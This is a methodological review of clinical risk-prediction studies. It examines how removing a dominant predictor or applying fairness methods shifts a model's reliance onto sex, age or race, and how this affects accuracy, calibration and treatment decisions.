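Yang, Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of deep vein thrombosis*, studied 1,717 intensive-care patients aged 75 or over, 15% of whom developed a clot. They removed D-dimer, repeated the predictor selection on the other 16 candidates, and got a model with seven predictors, including sex.

Sex was already in the original model, so its presence in the refitted model doesn't show a shift onto sex. The first selection picked eight predictors, and the second picked the same ones except D-dimer. In the original XGBoost model, sex ranked third by SHAP importance, behind D-dimer and C-reactive protein. Yang and colleagues don't state the size of sex's effect in percentage points or give a ranking for the refitted model, so sex may have become more important, less important or neither after D-dimer was removed.

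After D-dimer, the top-ranked predictor, was removed, the AUC went from 0.843 to 0.846, so the model lost no measurable discrimination. The other seven predictors, perhaps including sex, may have supplied the same information. Alternatively, the original model may have used D-dimer partly to fit noise. Its AUC was 0.924 on the training patients, well above its AUC on held-out patients, which suggests some overfitting. With roughly 80 clots among the held-out patients, a small real loss could also have gone unnoticed.

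Xia and Yang also repeated the selection, and their original sepsis model also included sex and predicted higher risk for women. They suggest that women with scarred lungs may live longer, giving them more time to catch an infection. Their check gave this little support, since the median stay in intensive care was 3.11 days for women and 3.01 for men.

Xia and Yang don't report whether sex was selected again after they deleted SOFA. Removing SOFA could have reduced the model's reliance on sex if men in this cohort had higher SOFA scores than similar women. They don't give SOFA scores by sex, so we can't tell whether that reliance should have risen or fallen.

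### Age before and after

*Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease Using Interpretable Regression* (Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten, 2026) uses data representing 88,875 American hospital stays by people aged 60 or over with Alzheimer's disease, 4.7% of which ended in death. Two of the strongest predictors were palliative care and a do-not-resuscitate order. Both largely reflect doctors' existing expectation that the patient will die, and they may not be available early in a hospital stay, so the researchers trained a second model without them. They kept age, sex and race in both models.

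Among the inputs that remained, the original XGBoost model had ranked respiratory failure first, then sepsis, kidney injury and age. In the refitted model, age moved up one place, ahead of kidney injury. The theory predicts a rise if older patients more often have a do-not-resuscitate order or palliative care, as seems likely. But the move was small, and the ranks don't show whether age had a larger effect or kidney injury a smaller one. The hospital's region also appeared among the leading inputs, perhaps because end-of-life care varies by region.

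Alkam and colleagues don't name sex among the leading inputs for either model. In their full logistic model, women had 14% lower odds of dying than men after adjustment for the other inputs. They don't report this figure with palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders removed from the model.

Stronger evidence about age comes from a small study of thyroid cancer, *Nomogram for postoperative pathological stratification of ≥0.2 cm clinically significant lymph node metastasis*. It covers 212 patients and recalculates the remaining odds ratios each time one predictor is removed. The strongest predictor was a measure of lymph-node spread, with an odds ratio of 3.02. Extranodal extension, where the cancer has broken through the wall of a lymph node, had an odds ratio nearly as high, at 2.94.

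When the researchers removed the measure of spread, the odds ratio for extranodal extension rose to 3.78, and the one for age moved from 0.84 to 0.77. On the log-odds scale, the coefficient for extranodal extension, the nearest clinical substitute, grew by 0.25, while the one for age grew by 0.09 in magnitude. But the age coefficient was much smaller to begin with, at −0.17, so it grew by half, compared with 23% for extranodal extension.

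Non-collapsibility can't easily explain this growth, because it normally shrinks the remaining coefficients when a predictor is removed. The model's penalty might explain some of it. The researchers used ridge regression, which pulls all coefficients towards zero, so a milder penalty in the refitted model could by itself have moved all five remaining odds ratios further from 1, as happened here. The sample is also small. Still, this is the only one of these studies in which we can directly compare a protected attribute's coefficient before and after the removal, and it changed in the direction of greater reliance. Deleting age from the full model raised the AUC slightly, from 0.839 to 0.842, so age wasn't improving discrimination in that model.

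### When the outcome's definition depends on sex

A model may also use sex because doctors apply different cut-offs to men and women. *Classification of pre-metabolic syndrome and metabolic syndrome using machine learning* (Yaikwawong, Kamdee and Chuengsamarn, 2026) studied 657 Thai adults. To be diagnosed with metabolic syndrome, a person must have a large waist and at least two other abnormalities, such as high blood pressure or low HDL cholesterol. A waist of 85 cm counts as large for a woman but not for a man, and the cut-off for HDL also differs by sex.

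Sex ranked fourth in their XGBoost model, although men made up almost the same share of patients with the full syndrome (35%) as of those with a milder form (37%). Sex was probably useful mainly for interpreting waist and HDL, so removing those two measurements might make it less important, since no sex-specific cut-off would be left to apply directly. But weight and body fat remained, and combining them with sex could help the model estimate waist size.

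Yaikwawong and colleagues removed the overlapping predictors in three steps, and the AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.912, 0.875 and 0.861. They didn't publish SHAP importances for any of the reduced models, which could have shown whether reliance shifted onto the remaining predictors.

In *Predicting low muscle strength from routine fitness-monitoring data in hypertensive older adults*, sex was the dominant predictor, again because the definition of low strength uses different thresholds for men and women. Sex alone gave an AUC of 0.660. The model with all inputs reached about 0.78, and removing sex lowered this to 0.705. When the researchers defined low strength relative to other people of the same sex, the AUC was 0.653. Much of the model's apparent performance came from the sex-specific thresholds, so a large effect of sex in such a model is weak evidence about biology or a shift of reliance.

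### The cases side by side

| Study | Patients and outcome | Predictor removed | AUC before and after | Top input afterwards | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Diabetic kidney disease; death, dialysis or transplant | eGFR | 0.78–0.79; not reported after | Serum creatinine | Sex not an input |
| *Smartphone-Based Physical Performance and Multidimensional Determinants of Self-Reported Knee Pain* | Older adults; knee pain | EQ-5D pain answer | 0.723; 0.724 | EQ-5D utility score | Next three inputs unchanged |
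| Yu and colleagues | Surgery for bleeding in the skull; sepsis | SOFA | 0.794; 0.757 | Glasgow Coma Scale, previously eighth | Sex not an input |
| Zhu, Lin and colleagues | Stroke; deep vein thrombosis | D-dimer | 0.917 with eight inputs; lower after | Lactate, or α-hydroxybutyrate dehydrogenase in the larger model | Sex not an input |
| Yang and colleagues | Intensive care, aged 75 or over; deep vein thrombosis | D-dimer | 0.843; 0.846 | Not reported | Sex selected both times |
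| Xia and Yang | Scarred lungs, intensive care; sepsis | SOFA | 0.837; 0.794 | Not reported | Sex selected before; not reported after |
| Alkam and colleagues | Alzheimer's disease; death in hospital | Palliative care and do-not-resuscitate order | 0.887; 0.811 | Respiratory failure, previously second | Age moved ahead of kidney injury |
| *Nomogram for postoperative pathological stratification of ≥0.2 cm clinically significant lymph node* | Thyroid cancer; lymph-node metastasis of 0.2 cm or more | Measure of lymph-node spread | 0.839; 0.801 | Extranodal extension | Odds ratio for age from 0.84 to 0.77 |
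| Yaikwawong and colleagues | Thai adults; metabolic syndrome | All overlapping measurements | 0.986; 0.861 | Not reported | Sex fourth before; not reported after |

In theory, reliance should shift first to whatever best predicts the deleted input. The kidney, knee and sepsis cases fit this prediction well, but they are easy cases because the predictor that replaced the deleted one was either an ingredient of it or a score calculated from it. The thyroid study also fits, while the stroke study is harder to judge.

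Under the theory, the model should also rely more on sex when clinical substitutes are poor and the deleted predictor differs between otherwise similar men and women. These studies hardly test that, because a test would need sex in the refitted model, a measure of its effect before and after the deletion, and the deleted predictor's values by sex, and no study in the table reports all three. The hospital studies that assessed calibration did so only for all patients together, so they couldn't have detected opposite errors in women and men.

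A small fall in AUC after a predictor is removed doesn't show how much the original model used it, or what the retrained model uses in its place. *Predicting treatment-related cardiovascular risks in breast cancer patients* reports that removing prior heart disease lowered the AUC from 0.790 to 0.777, and concludes that the model doesn't rely on it excessively. *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* draws a similar conclusion about a possibly circular risk factor, whose removal lowered the AUC from 0.800 to 0.765. Both conclusions are reasonable only as claims about how well a retrained model can perform. In the knee-pain study, the most important input changed even though the AUC barely moved.

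The Alzheimer's study could provide a much better answer with little extra work. Alkam and colleagues have already fitted logistic models with and without the two end-of-life predictors, and both versions include age, sex and race. Their code is public, and other researchers can apply for the data. Someone could test both models by switching patients' recorded sex.

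## What happened to explanations when clinical models were debiased across groups?

Several research groups have examined how debiasing clinical models changed the models' explanations. Race and gender-related inputs gained importance in some models and lost it in others, but the evidence is mostly thin.

The evidence is also indirect, because these researchers were trying to reduce differences between groups, not to weaken a dominant predictor. If a protected attribute gains importance in one of their models, the cause may be the fairness method itself rather than the loss of information from another input.

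### Equal error rates can require more use of sex

This work often aims for equalised odds. A model meets this target if it flags patients who have the outcome at the same rate in every group, and does the same for patients who don't have it. The equalised-odds gap is the larger of the two between-group differences in these rates.

Suppose a hospital treats everyone in the example cohort who has the marker. It then treats 87% of the men who have the outcome and 68% of the women who do. Among patients without the outcome, it treats 45% of the men and 19% of the women, a gap of 26 percentage points. The rule ignores sex, but the gap arises because the marker is more common in men.

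One way to close the gap is to treat every woman with the marker, a random quarter of the women without it, a random 88% of the men with it, and no men without it. The hospital then treats 76% of patients with the outcome and 40% of those without it in both sexes. But being male, which made no difference before, now lowers a patient's chance of treatment by 12 percentage points if he has the marker and by 25 if he doesn't. A fairness method can therefore reach its target by relying more on sex, much as sex–outcome weights reversed the effect of sex.

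### How far do rankings move?

Exponentiated gradient reduction is a popular fairness method that produces a random mixture of models. It trains the models in series, each correcting the earlier ones' violations of a fairness constraint, and then combines them. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) applied it to four kinds of model on three datasets, with equalised odds as the constraint and race, coded as Black or non-Black, as the protected attribute.

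One dataset covers feverish children aged two or younger. The models predict urinary tract infection from seven yes-or-no inputs, including race. Another covers 24,468 patients taking anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and has 210 inputs for predicting a major bleed. The third comes from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, so it isn't clinical. It has nine inputs.

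The method reduced the gaps on the infection data from 29–54 points to 3–16, and on the reoffending data from 31–40 points to 7 or less. On the bleeding data, no model had a gap above 8 points before debiasing.

Anderson and Visweswaran ranked each model's inputs by average absolute SHAP value and calculated the rank correlation between the original and debiased models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

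| Model | Urinary infection (7 inputs) | Reoffending (9 inputs) | Bleeding (210 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Logistic regression kept its ranking almost intact, and the neural networks changed most. With only seven inputs, it is possible to work out what some of these numbers mean, because the correlation is

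1 − (sum of squared changes in rank) / 56

For logistic regression on the infection data, 0.96 means that only one pair of neighbouring inputs swapped places. For the random forest, 0.93 means that two such pairs swapped. The neural network's 0.61 reflects a much bigger change, such as the first input swapping with the fourth, the second with the third, and the fifth with the sixth.

The study's significance test is misleading here. Its null hypothesis is that the two rankings are unrelated, so a significant result shows that they resemble each other. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that they differ, since with seven inputs even very similar rankings can miss a strict threshold. Anderson and Visweswaran nevertheless count such cases as significant changes, including the random forest's two small swaps, where the result missed the 0.001 level. On the bleeding data, the neural network's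 correlation among non-Black patients was only 0.76, yet they count this as stable because almost any positive correlation is significant with 210 inputs.

Ordinary retraining would be a better comparison, because it could easily swap one or two neighbouring pairs. The study compares one original model with one debiased model in each case, so it can't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of retraining.

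The largest change also comes from the least useful model. On the infection data, the neural network detected 52% of infections before debiasing and 1% after. A model that flags almost nobody makes nearly equal errors in both groups, so it satisfies the fairness constraint without having learned to predict more fairly. Its SHAP values explain small differences among predictions that almost all lead to the same classification.

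The bleeding results may have a different problem, leakage between the training and test sets. Only 2.3% of the patients had a bleed, but the logistic model's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of the test cases did. The researchers probably balanced the data by copying or synthesising bleeding cases. If they did this before setting the test cases aside, the test set would contain near-copies of training patients. That would explain why the other three models reached AUCs of 0.99 or more, and make the apparent stability of their explanations hard to trust.

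Finally, a rank correlation has no direction. It shows that inputs moved, but not whether race was among them or whether it moved up.

### More gender-related features in an Alzheimer's model

Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026), in *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, report something closer to a shift towards gender. They studied 757 people, 157 with Alzheimer's disease and 600 with mild cognitive impairment, a less severe condition. Their models distinguished the two using memory tests, brain scans, genes and demographic data. They tried five debiasing methods, with sex as the protected attribute, and expected debiasing to move the models away from demographic proxies and towards features of the disease.

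They looked most closely at a logistic model combined with a disparate impact remover, which alters the inputs so that their distributions differ less between women and men. They used LIME to explain individual predictions. LIME slightly changes one patient's inputs many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. They then tested which features had an average contribution different from zero.

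Before debiasing, no feature was significant in both women and men. Afterwards, four were: caregiving ability, shrinkage in one area of the brain, retirement status and a genetic variant. Depression was significant only in women. The number of features that the researchers class as gender-related, such as caregiving and retirement, rose in both sexes.

These explanations cover eight people, three women and five men. The researchers chose them because the original model had misdiagnosed them and the debiased model diagnosed them correctly, so their explanations were bound to change. A full comparison would include everyone, especially the people whose diagnoses stayed the same. With groups this small, a feature can also become significant because its contributions happen to be similar, even if they are tiny.

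A rise in the number of gender-related features after debiasing doesn't establish that the model relies more on sex. If the method has made retirement status look more alike in women and men, the model can rely on it more while getting less information from it about a patient's sex.

Disparate impact is one sex's rate of positive results divided by the other's, so 1 means equality. The change from 1.167 to 0.823, which the study's abstract describes as a reduction in disparity, moved the ratio slightly further from 1, on the opposite side. Those figures also describe the dataset, not the models' predictions. The logistic model's ratio was already 0.997 before debiasing and moved to 1.029. There was little imbalance to correct, since 20% of the women and 21% of the men in the sample had Alzheimer's disease.

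The researchers also used adversarial debiasing, in which one network predicts the diagnosis while a second predicts the patient's sex from the first network's learned features. The first network is trained to make the second one's predictions fail. In the resulting model, SHAP ranked a memory test, a questionnaire about daily activities, age and the size of the medial temporal lobe highest. Sex wasn't prominent, which Neufang and colleagues take as a sign that the training reduced dependence on it. But they give no SHAP ranking for a comparable model before debiasing, and sex may not have been prominent there either.

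Neufang and colleagues also trained this model with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the best combination of accuracy and fairness, which makes the method look better than a typical run would. Even so, its difference in error rates between the sexes was −0.165, compared with −0.036 for the ordinary logistic model before debiasing. They consider this kind of measure especially relevant in the clinic.

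### When one group's deaths count for more

The clearest rise in a protected attribute's importance comes from an older study of cancer survival, *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained neural networks to predict who would die within five years, using 199,000 American breast cancer cases, 81% of them in White patients. The networks missed many deaths, and more in some groups than in others.

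As a remedy, the researchers trained a separate model for each underrepresented group. For Asian patients, they used the whole training set and added copies of the records of Asian patients who had died. They tried up to 19 rounds of copying and kept the model that performed best. In another version, they gave those records extra weight, which has much the same effect. This raised the share of Asian patients' deaths that the model detected from 62% to 80%.

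Two variables that record race ranked fifth and sixth in both Asian-specific models, higher than in the original model. In a similar study of lung cancer, where the rarer outcome was survival, race ranked 16th in the model for Black patients but wasn't in the original model's top 18. It also stayed outside the top 18 when the rarer outcome was weighted equally in all groups.

Copying the records of one group's deaths creates a strong association between that group and death in the training data. If 10% of a group die and each death counts ten times, the group's apparent death rate becomes 53%. A model with race as an input can fit this rate by raising the predicted risk for everyone in the group, so one would expect race to become more important.

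Race's rise in the ranking matters less in practice than it appears to. Afrose and colleagues intend the Asian-specific model only for Asian patients, so race is the same for every patient it scores. Unless race interacts with other inputs, it mainly raises everyone's score, which is similar to lowering the cut-off. That probably doesn't fully explain the model's benefit, because the researchers also tried group-specific cut-offs with the original model and found they helped little.

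The exact ranks are fragile because they come from one randomly selected model per task and depend on how the researchers combined the several columns that encode a categorical input. Averaging the columns gave the ranks above. Summing them instead pushed irrelevant inputs such as the patient's county to the top, because county has hundreds of columns.

### Models in which demographic inputs lost importance

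Goswami, Chatterjee and Sekh (2026) report the opposite result in *FairMed-XGB*. After debiasing, they write, their models relied less on features that act as proxies for gender. They trained XGBoost models on seven sets of emergency and intensive-care records and added a penalty for differences between the sexes. The penalty combines the gap in positive predictions, the distance between the two sexes' distributions of predicted scores, and a measure of inequality among all predictions. A search procedure chose the weight of each part.

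Their evidence for that is a set of SHAP plots without numbers. Their algorithm calculates the difference between women's and men's average SHAP values for each input, which would have been a direct test, but they don't report the results.

The predictions themselves remained very unequal. In the three datasets from eICU, an American intensive-care database, the gap in the rate of positive predictions between the sexes fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.80–0.89, which is still a difference of at least 80 percentage points. In the other four datasets, from a Boston emergency department, the gaps fell by 17% to 60% according to the study's table, although its text gives a range of 40% to 51%.

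Gaps near 0.99 are extraordinary for a clinical outcome, and Goswami and colleagues never name the outcome. They also list percentages of women and men "predicted" that add up to about 100 in each set, such as 45% and 55%. These can't be the rates of positive predictions, because the gap in that example would then be 10 points, not 99. All the figures would make sense if the models were predicting the patients' sex, in which case the results would have no bearing on clinical risk.

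Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did better work on a related problem in *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities*. Hospital records often lack whole types of data, such as scans or notes, and which types are missing can itself predict the outcome. The researchers wanted to stop models from exploiting this and other shortcuts, but they didn't try to equalise groups.

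The method trains two networks side by side, one meant to capture causes of the outcome and the other spurious patterns. During training, it pairs one patient's causal part with another patient's spurious part, so that the final classifier learns to ignore the spurious part. On a hospital's records of atrial fibrillation, adding the method to an existing model raised the AUC for classifying the condition from 0.825 to 0.856. Age dropped out of the ten most important inputs.

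Zhu, Sun and colleagues conclude that their method reduces dependence on spurious demographic correlations. It may, but age could have fallen only from tenth to eleventh in importance. The comparison covers a single category, atrial fibrillation that comes and goes, in an unpublished dataset that the researchers describe as small. The Shapley values are also normalised, so age could have lost rank because other inputs gained importance. Age is a well-known risk factor for atrial fibrillation, so a model that uses it less isn't necessarily better.

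Two other studies offer weaker support. *FAIM* presents a method for picking fairer models from a set of nearly equally accurate ones. On emergency-department data, the patient's description of their pain became less important in the fairer model. That is a clinical input, so the change doesn't directly show whether reliance on race or sex changed. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* compares racial and ethnic groups within one fairness-aware model. For most leading inputs, the size of the SHAP values didn't differ significantly between groups. But similar SHAP values across groups don't show whether debiasing changed the model's reliance on race, and the comparison doesn't include a model from before debiasing.

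### What happens to a dominant predictor under a fairness constraint?

The closest study to this question is a simulation outside medicine. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) created an artificial population of loan applicants in two groups, one wealthier and more likely to have a job, a car and a house. They varied how strongly the lender favoured the wealthier group and that group's share of the population, which gave 16 scenarios. They trained classifiers with and without several fairness methods. A constraint that equalises approval rates gave the fairest results in all 16 scenarios when the classifier learned from all the data at once.

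To see how this constraint changed the classifiers, they used a version of Shapley values that also covers pairs of inputs. A pair's value is the difference between its joint effect and the sum of the two separate effects. For example, two inputs that carry the same information have a smaller joint effect than that sum.

The original classifiers tended to rely on a few dominant inputs, which also appeared in most of the strong pairs. The constraint usually spread this influence over more inputs. In the least biased scenario, loan history no longer dominated and other inputs gained influence. In the most biased one, the loan amount lost much of its weight, but the strongest pair kept its influence. Inácio and colleagues suggest that weakening this pair would have reduced accuracy too much. Pairs with overlapping information mostly did not change.

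So a fairness constraint can weaken a dominant predictor without removing it, and the classifier then relies more on other inputs. Each of these explanations covers one randomly chosen applicant, although the researchers report that the patterns held in most cases. The explanations don't show that the classifiers relied more on group membership.

*Machine learning-based mortality prediction in critically ill patients with hypertension* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) did nearly the reverse of deleting the strongest predictor, keeping only the 30 inputs with the highest SHAP values. It used records of 88,084 patients, 3.9% of whom died in hospital. The smaller models had smaller differences between the sexes, and three debiasing methods then added little. One plausible reason is that the models gained little from weak proxies for sex when they had strong clinical inputs, such as consciousness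 scores and kidney function, and that many of those proxies had been removed. But this was an easy case, because the death rate was almost the same for men (4.0%) and women (3.9%).

### Explaining the correction instead of the model

Comparing two SHAP rankings shows only indirectly what a fairness method did. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) proposes two more direct approaches. One assigns each input a share of the unfairness, so that the shares add up to the gap between groups. The other leaves the original model unchanged and trains a correction to add to it. Because Shapley values are additive, a developer can then explain the original model, the correction and the final model separately.

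In the example cohort, the marker contributes 12 points of the original model's 14-point gap between men and women, and sex contributes 2. After sex–outcome reweighting, the marker still contributes about 12, but sex contributes between −9 and −10. Reweighting therefore narrows the gap almost entirely by changing how the model uses sex.

An ordinary SHAP ranking would show only that sex had become more important, while an analysis of unfairness would show that sex now offsets most of the gap caused by the marker.

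### Why do the studies disagree?

| Study | Debiasing method | Protected attribute an input? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrose and colleagues | Copies or upweights one group's rarer outcome | Yes, race | SHAP rank | Race rose |
| Neufang and colleagues | Makes inputs more alike in both sexes | Unclear | Significant LIME features in eight people | More gender-related features |
| Anderson and Visweswaran | Equalised-odds constraint | Yes, race, in the infection data | Rank correlation | Rankings changed, direction unknown |
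| Goswami and colleagues | Penalty on differences between the sexes | Unclear | SHAP plots | Less use of proxies, no figures |
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | Separates causal from spurious patterns | Yes, age | Membership of the top ten | Age dropped out |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the debiasing methods, which work in opposite directions. Afrose and colleagues' copying builds an association between race and the outcome into the training data, so the model can fit those data better by using race. Zhu, Sun and colleagues' method is designed to remove associations that it treats as spurious, and age may have been part of one.

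It also matters whether the model can use the protected attribute to offset other inputs or has to work through proxies. Afrose and colleagues applied the same copying method to models that predict deaths and deterioration in hospital from 17 clinical inputs, without race or age, and the leading inputs stayed much the same. This fits the theory, but it is only a rough comparison because the patients and outcomes also differed.

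The measures are the weakest part, because none of them gives the size of the effect of sex or race. The effect of race would be easy to measure in Anderson and Visweswaran's infection models. Their seven yes-or-no inputs allow only 128 different patients, or 64 pairs who differ only in race. Anyone with the original and debiased models could calculate the effect for every pair and see how much debiasing changed it.

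## What does the shift cost or save in accuracy and calibration?

Removing the marker from the example cohort's model makes its predictions much less accurate. If the effect of sex is then allowed to grow, the model recovers a little of that accuracy, and its average predictions remain correct for both women and men. Holding the effect of sex at its original 2 percentage points loses both benefits, although the extra loss of accuracy is only about a tenth of the loss from removing the marker.

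### Why a calibrated model has no choice

Suppose a developer removes the marker and wants the model to be calibrated for every combination of the remaining inputs, sex and *Z*. The observed risk in each combination then fixes the prediction:

0.05 + 0.40 × (0.30 + 0.30*S*) + 0.02*S* + 0.10*Z* = 0.17 + 0.14*S* + 0.10*Z*

The bracketed term is the share of each sex that has the marker. The effect of sex is 14 points, matching the earlier least-squares result. But this derivation assumes only that the model is calibrated, so it applies to neural networks and decision trees as well as linear formulas.

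A developer can still hold the effect of sex at some smaller value *d* and keep the average over all patients correct. The predictions are then too high for women and too low for men, each by (0.14 − *d*)/2 on average, and the Brier score rises by the square of that error. At *d* = 0.02, the error is 6 points and the Brier score rises by 0.0036. At *d* = 0.08, halfway between 0.02 and 0.14, the error is 3 points and the score rises by 0.0009, a quarter as much. A small reduction in the effect of sex therefore raises the Brier score only slightly, but each further point of reduction raises it by more than the last.

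### Four models on the same patients

The table compares the expected performance of four models, all with unlimited training data. For the third model, the developer averages the marker out by training with it included and then entering its population average, 0.45, for every patient.

| Model | Effect of being male (points) | Brier score | AUC | Average prediction for women | Average prediction for men |
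|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +2 | 0.1625 | 0.78 | Correct | Correct |
| Marker removed, model refitted | +14 | 0.1985 | 0.62 | Correct | Correct |
| Marker averaged out | +2 | 0.2021 | 0.60 | 6 points too high | 6 points too low |
| Marker and sex both removed | 0 | 0.2034 | 0.56 | 7 points too high | 7 points too low |

Predicting 29% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.2059, so none of these models predicts well without the marker. Removing the marker worsens the score by 0.0360, and holding the effect of sex at 2 points worsens it by another 0.0036.

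The usual checks would miss much of the damage in the last two models. The model with neither the marker nor sex predicts 24% for patients without *Z*, which matches their actual outcome rate, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though the rate is 17% among women and 31% among men. Checking the AUC separately in women and men wouldn't reveal the problem either, because all three models without the marker rank patients by *Z* alone within each sex and therefore have the same AUC there.

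### What happens at a treatment threshold

Take again the hospital that treats every patient whose predicted risk is above 30%. To count the consequences, clinical researchers often use net benefit:

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold, which determines the last factor. A hospital that sets the threshold at 30% is indifferent about treating patients at exactly that risk. Of ten such patients, three will have the outcome and seven won't, so the hospital must think the benefit of three useful treatments equals the harm of seven needless ones. Each false positive therefore counts 3/7 as much as a true positive.

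| Model | Men treated | Women treated | Sensitivity in men | Sensitivity in women | Net benefit per 100 men | Net benefit per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60% | 30% | 87% | 68% | 18.9 | 8.6 |
| Marker removed, model refitted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8.6 | 0 |
| Marker averaged out | 50% | 50% | 57% | 61% | 7.9 | −2.1 |

(The model with neither the marker nor sex makes the same decisions as the averaged-out model, because both treat the patients with *Z*.)

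Sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the hospital treats, is 0% for women under the refitted model and 61% under the averaged-out model. The averaged-out model's error rates for women and men are within 5 percentage points of each other, so it would pass most fairness audits.

The two models rank in the opposite order on net benefit. The averaged-out model estimates a 33% risk for women with *Z* and so recommends treating them, but their actual average risk is 27%, which is below the treatment threshold. Per 100 women, this leads to 13.5 useful treatments and 36.5 needless ones, which is slightly worse than treating no women at all. The refitted model correctly estimates the risk for women with *Z* at 27% and does not recommend treating them.

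The refitted model still isn't good for women. Almost a third of them have the marker and a true risk of about 50%, but they go untreated because the model can no longer distinguish them from the rest. Calibration within sex guarantees only that the average predicted risk is right among patients the model can't distinguish. It can't replace the missing information, so both sexes do far better under the full model.

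Holding down the effect of sex can change treatment decisions only at thresholds between 17% and 41%, where the refitted model's predictions lie. At a threshold of 10%, using any of the three models without the marker would mean treating everybody, and at 50% it would mean treating nobody.

Training a model for good decisions instead of accurate probabilities wouldn't prevent the shift in the example cohort. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) propose training on a smooth approximation of net benefit, because net benefit itself jumps whenever a patient's predicted risk crosses the threshold, which makes it awkward for the usual training methods. Without the marker, though, the decisions with the highest net benefit at 30% are to treat all the men and none of the women, and a model that has sex as an input would learn to make them.

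### What happens when developers leave out race

No clinical study makes this four-way comparison, but several measure what happens when developers stop a model from using race. This is a close parallel because race often predicts an outcome through its correlation with causes missing from the model, just as sex in the refitted model stands in for the missing marker.

The clearest example is a model that estimates a woman's six-year risk of advanced breast cancer and is used to help decide how often she should have a mammogram. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this model with a version that excludes race and ethnicity, using records of 931,186 women. Without race and ethnicity, the AUC fell slightly overall, from 0.682 to 0.677, but rose slightly among Black women, from 0.653 to 0.656.

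Calibration, however, varied by race. Among women screened every year, the version without race predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred in Black women, 28% too many in Asian women, and 8% too many in White women, who made up most of the cohort. The example cohort shows the same pattern, with ranking within each group preserved but average predicted risk too low for some groups and too high for others.

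The errors changed who would be offered more screening. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the original model put 75.3% in the intermediate or high risk categories, compared with 47.5% for the version without race. Among Asian women who developed it, removing race raised the share from 6.1% to 16.7%. The original model also put 58.5% of all Black women in those categories, compared with 24.1% without race, so catching more cancers meant extra tests for many women who would never develop one.

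The original model's ratio of predicted to observed cancers was exactly 1.00 in every racial group, for both annual and two-yearly screening. A model with a separate term for each group automatically reproduces the group averages of its training data, so Kerlikowske and colleagues probably tested it on the patients used to fit it. It would be somewhat less well calibrated on new patients. The errors of the version without race seem too large to explain in this way.

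*Designing equitable algorithms* gives a similar example of diabetes screening. If an algorithm cannot use race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients get one that will probably do them more harm than good.

### A case where the decisions barely suffered

Poor calibration within a group doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 Californian patients who had had surgery for bowel cancer. They built one model without race and ethnicity and another that included them, both as a predictor and in combination with cancer stage. Both models had an overall AUC of 0.75.

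The model without race was well calibrated overall but had a calibration slope of 1.51 in Black patients. A slope above the ideal value of 1 means the predictions are too close together, so they are too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Including race brought the slope down to 1.09.

Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority groups, but their net benefit figures provide only mixed support for this. They used a 5% threshold, because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test, and expressed net benefit as a percentage of the highest possible value.

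| Strategy | All patients | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without race | 65.4 | 62.7 | 72.5 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Model with race | 64.6 | 60.4 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Follow everyone closely | 59.8 | 50.5 | 70.5 | 67.5 | 62.3 |

Including race helped two of the groups a little and slightly hurt the other two, including Black patients, for whom calibration had improved a lot. For Hispanic patients, neither model did as well as following every patient closely. The low threshold probably helps explain these results. Both models flagged about 70% of the patients who had no recurrence, so most patients were well above the cut-off and moderate errors in their predicted risk made no difference to their care.

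The number of patients affected is also small. The share of recurrences missed among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients fell from 10.0% to 1.6% when the model included race. With 490 such patients and a recurrence rate of 12.5%, that is a difference of about five people.

Khor and colleagues also tried letting race change the effect of every predictor, and fitting a separate model for each group. The results were worse. The overall AUC fell to 0.73, and with the first method the calibration slope among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients was 0.58, meaning the predictions were much too spread out. Both approaches need enough patients in each group to learn how the groups differ.

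### What fairness penalties cost

Instead of removing an input, a developer can add a penalty that grows with the difference in predictions between groups. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) ran the largest early test of this in medicine, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They trained neural networks on three American databases, the largest with over 8 million patients, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute, each with six kinds of penalty at ten strengths.

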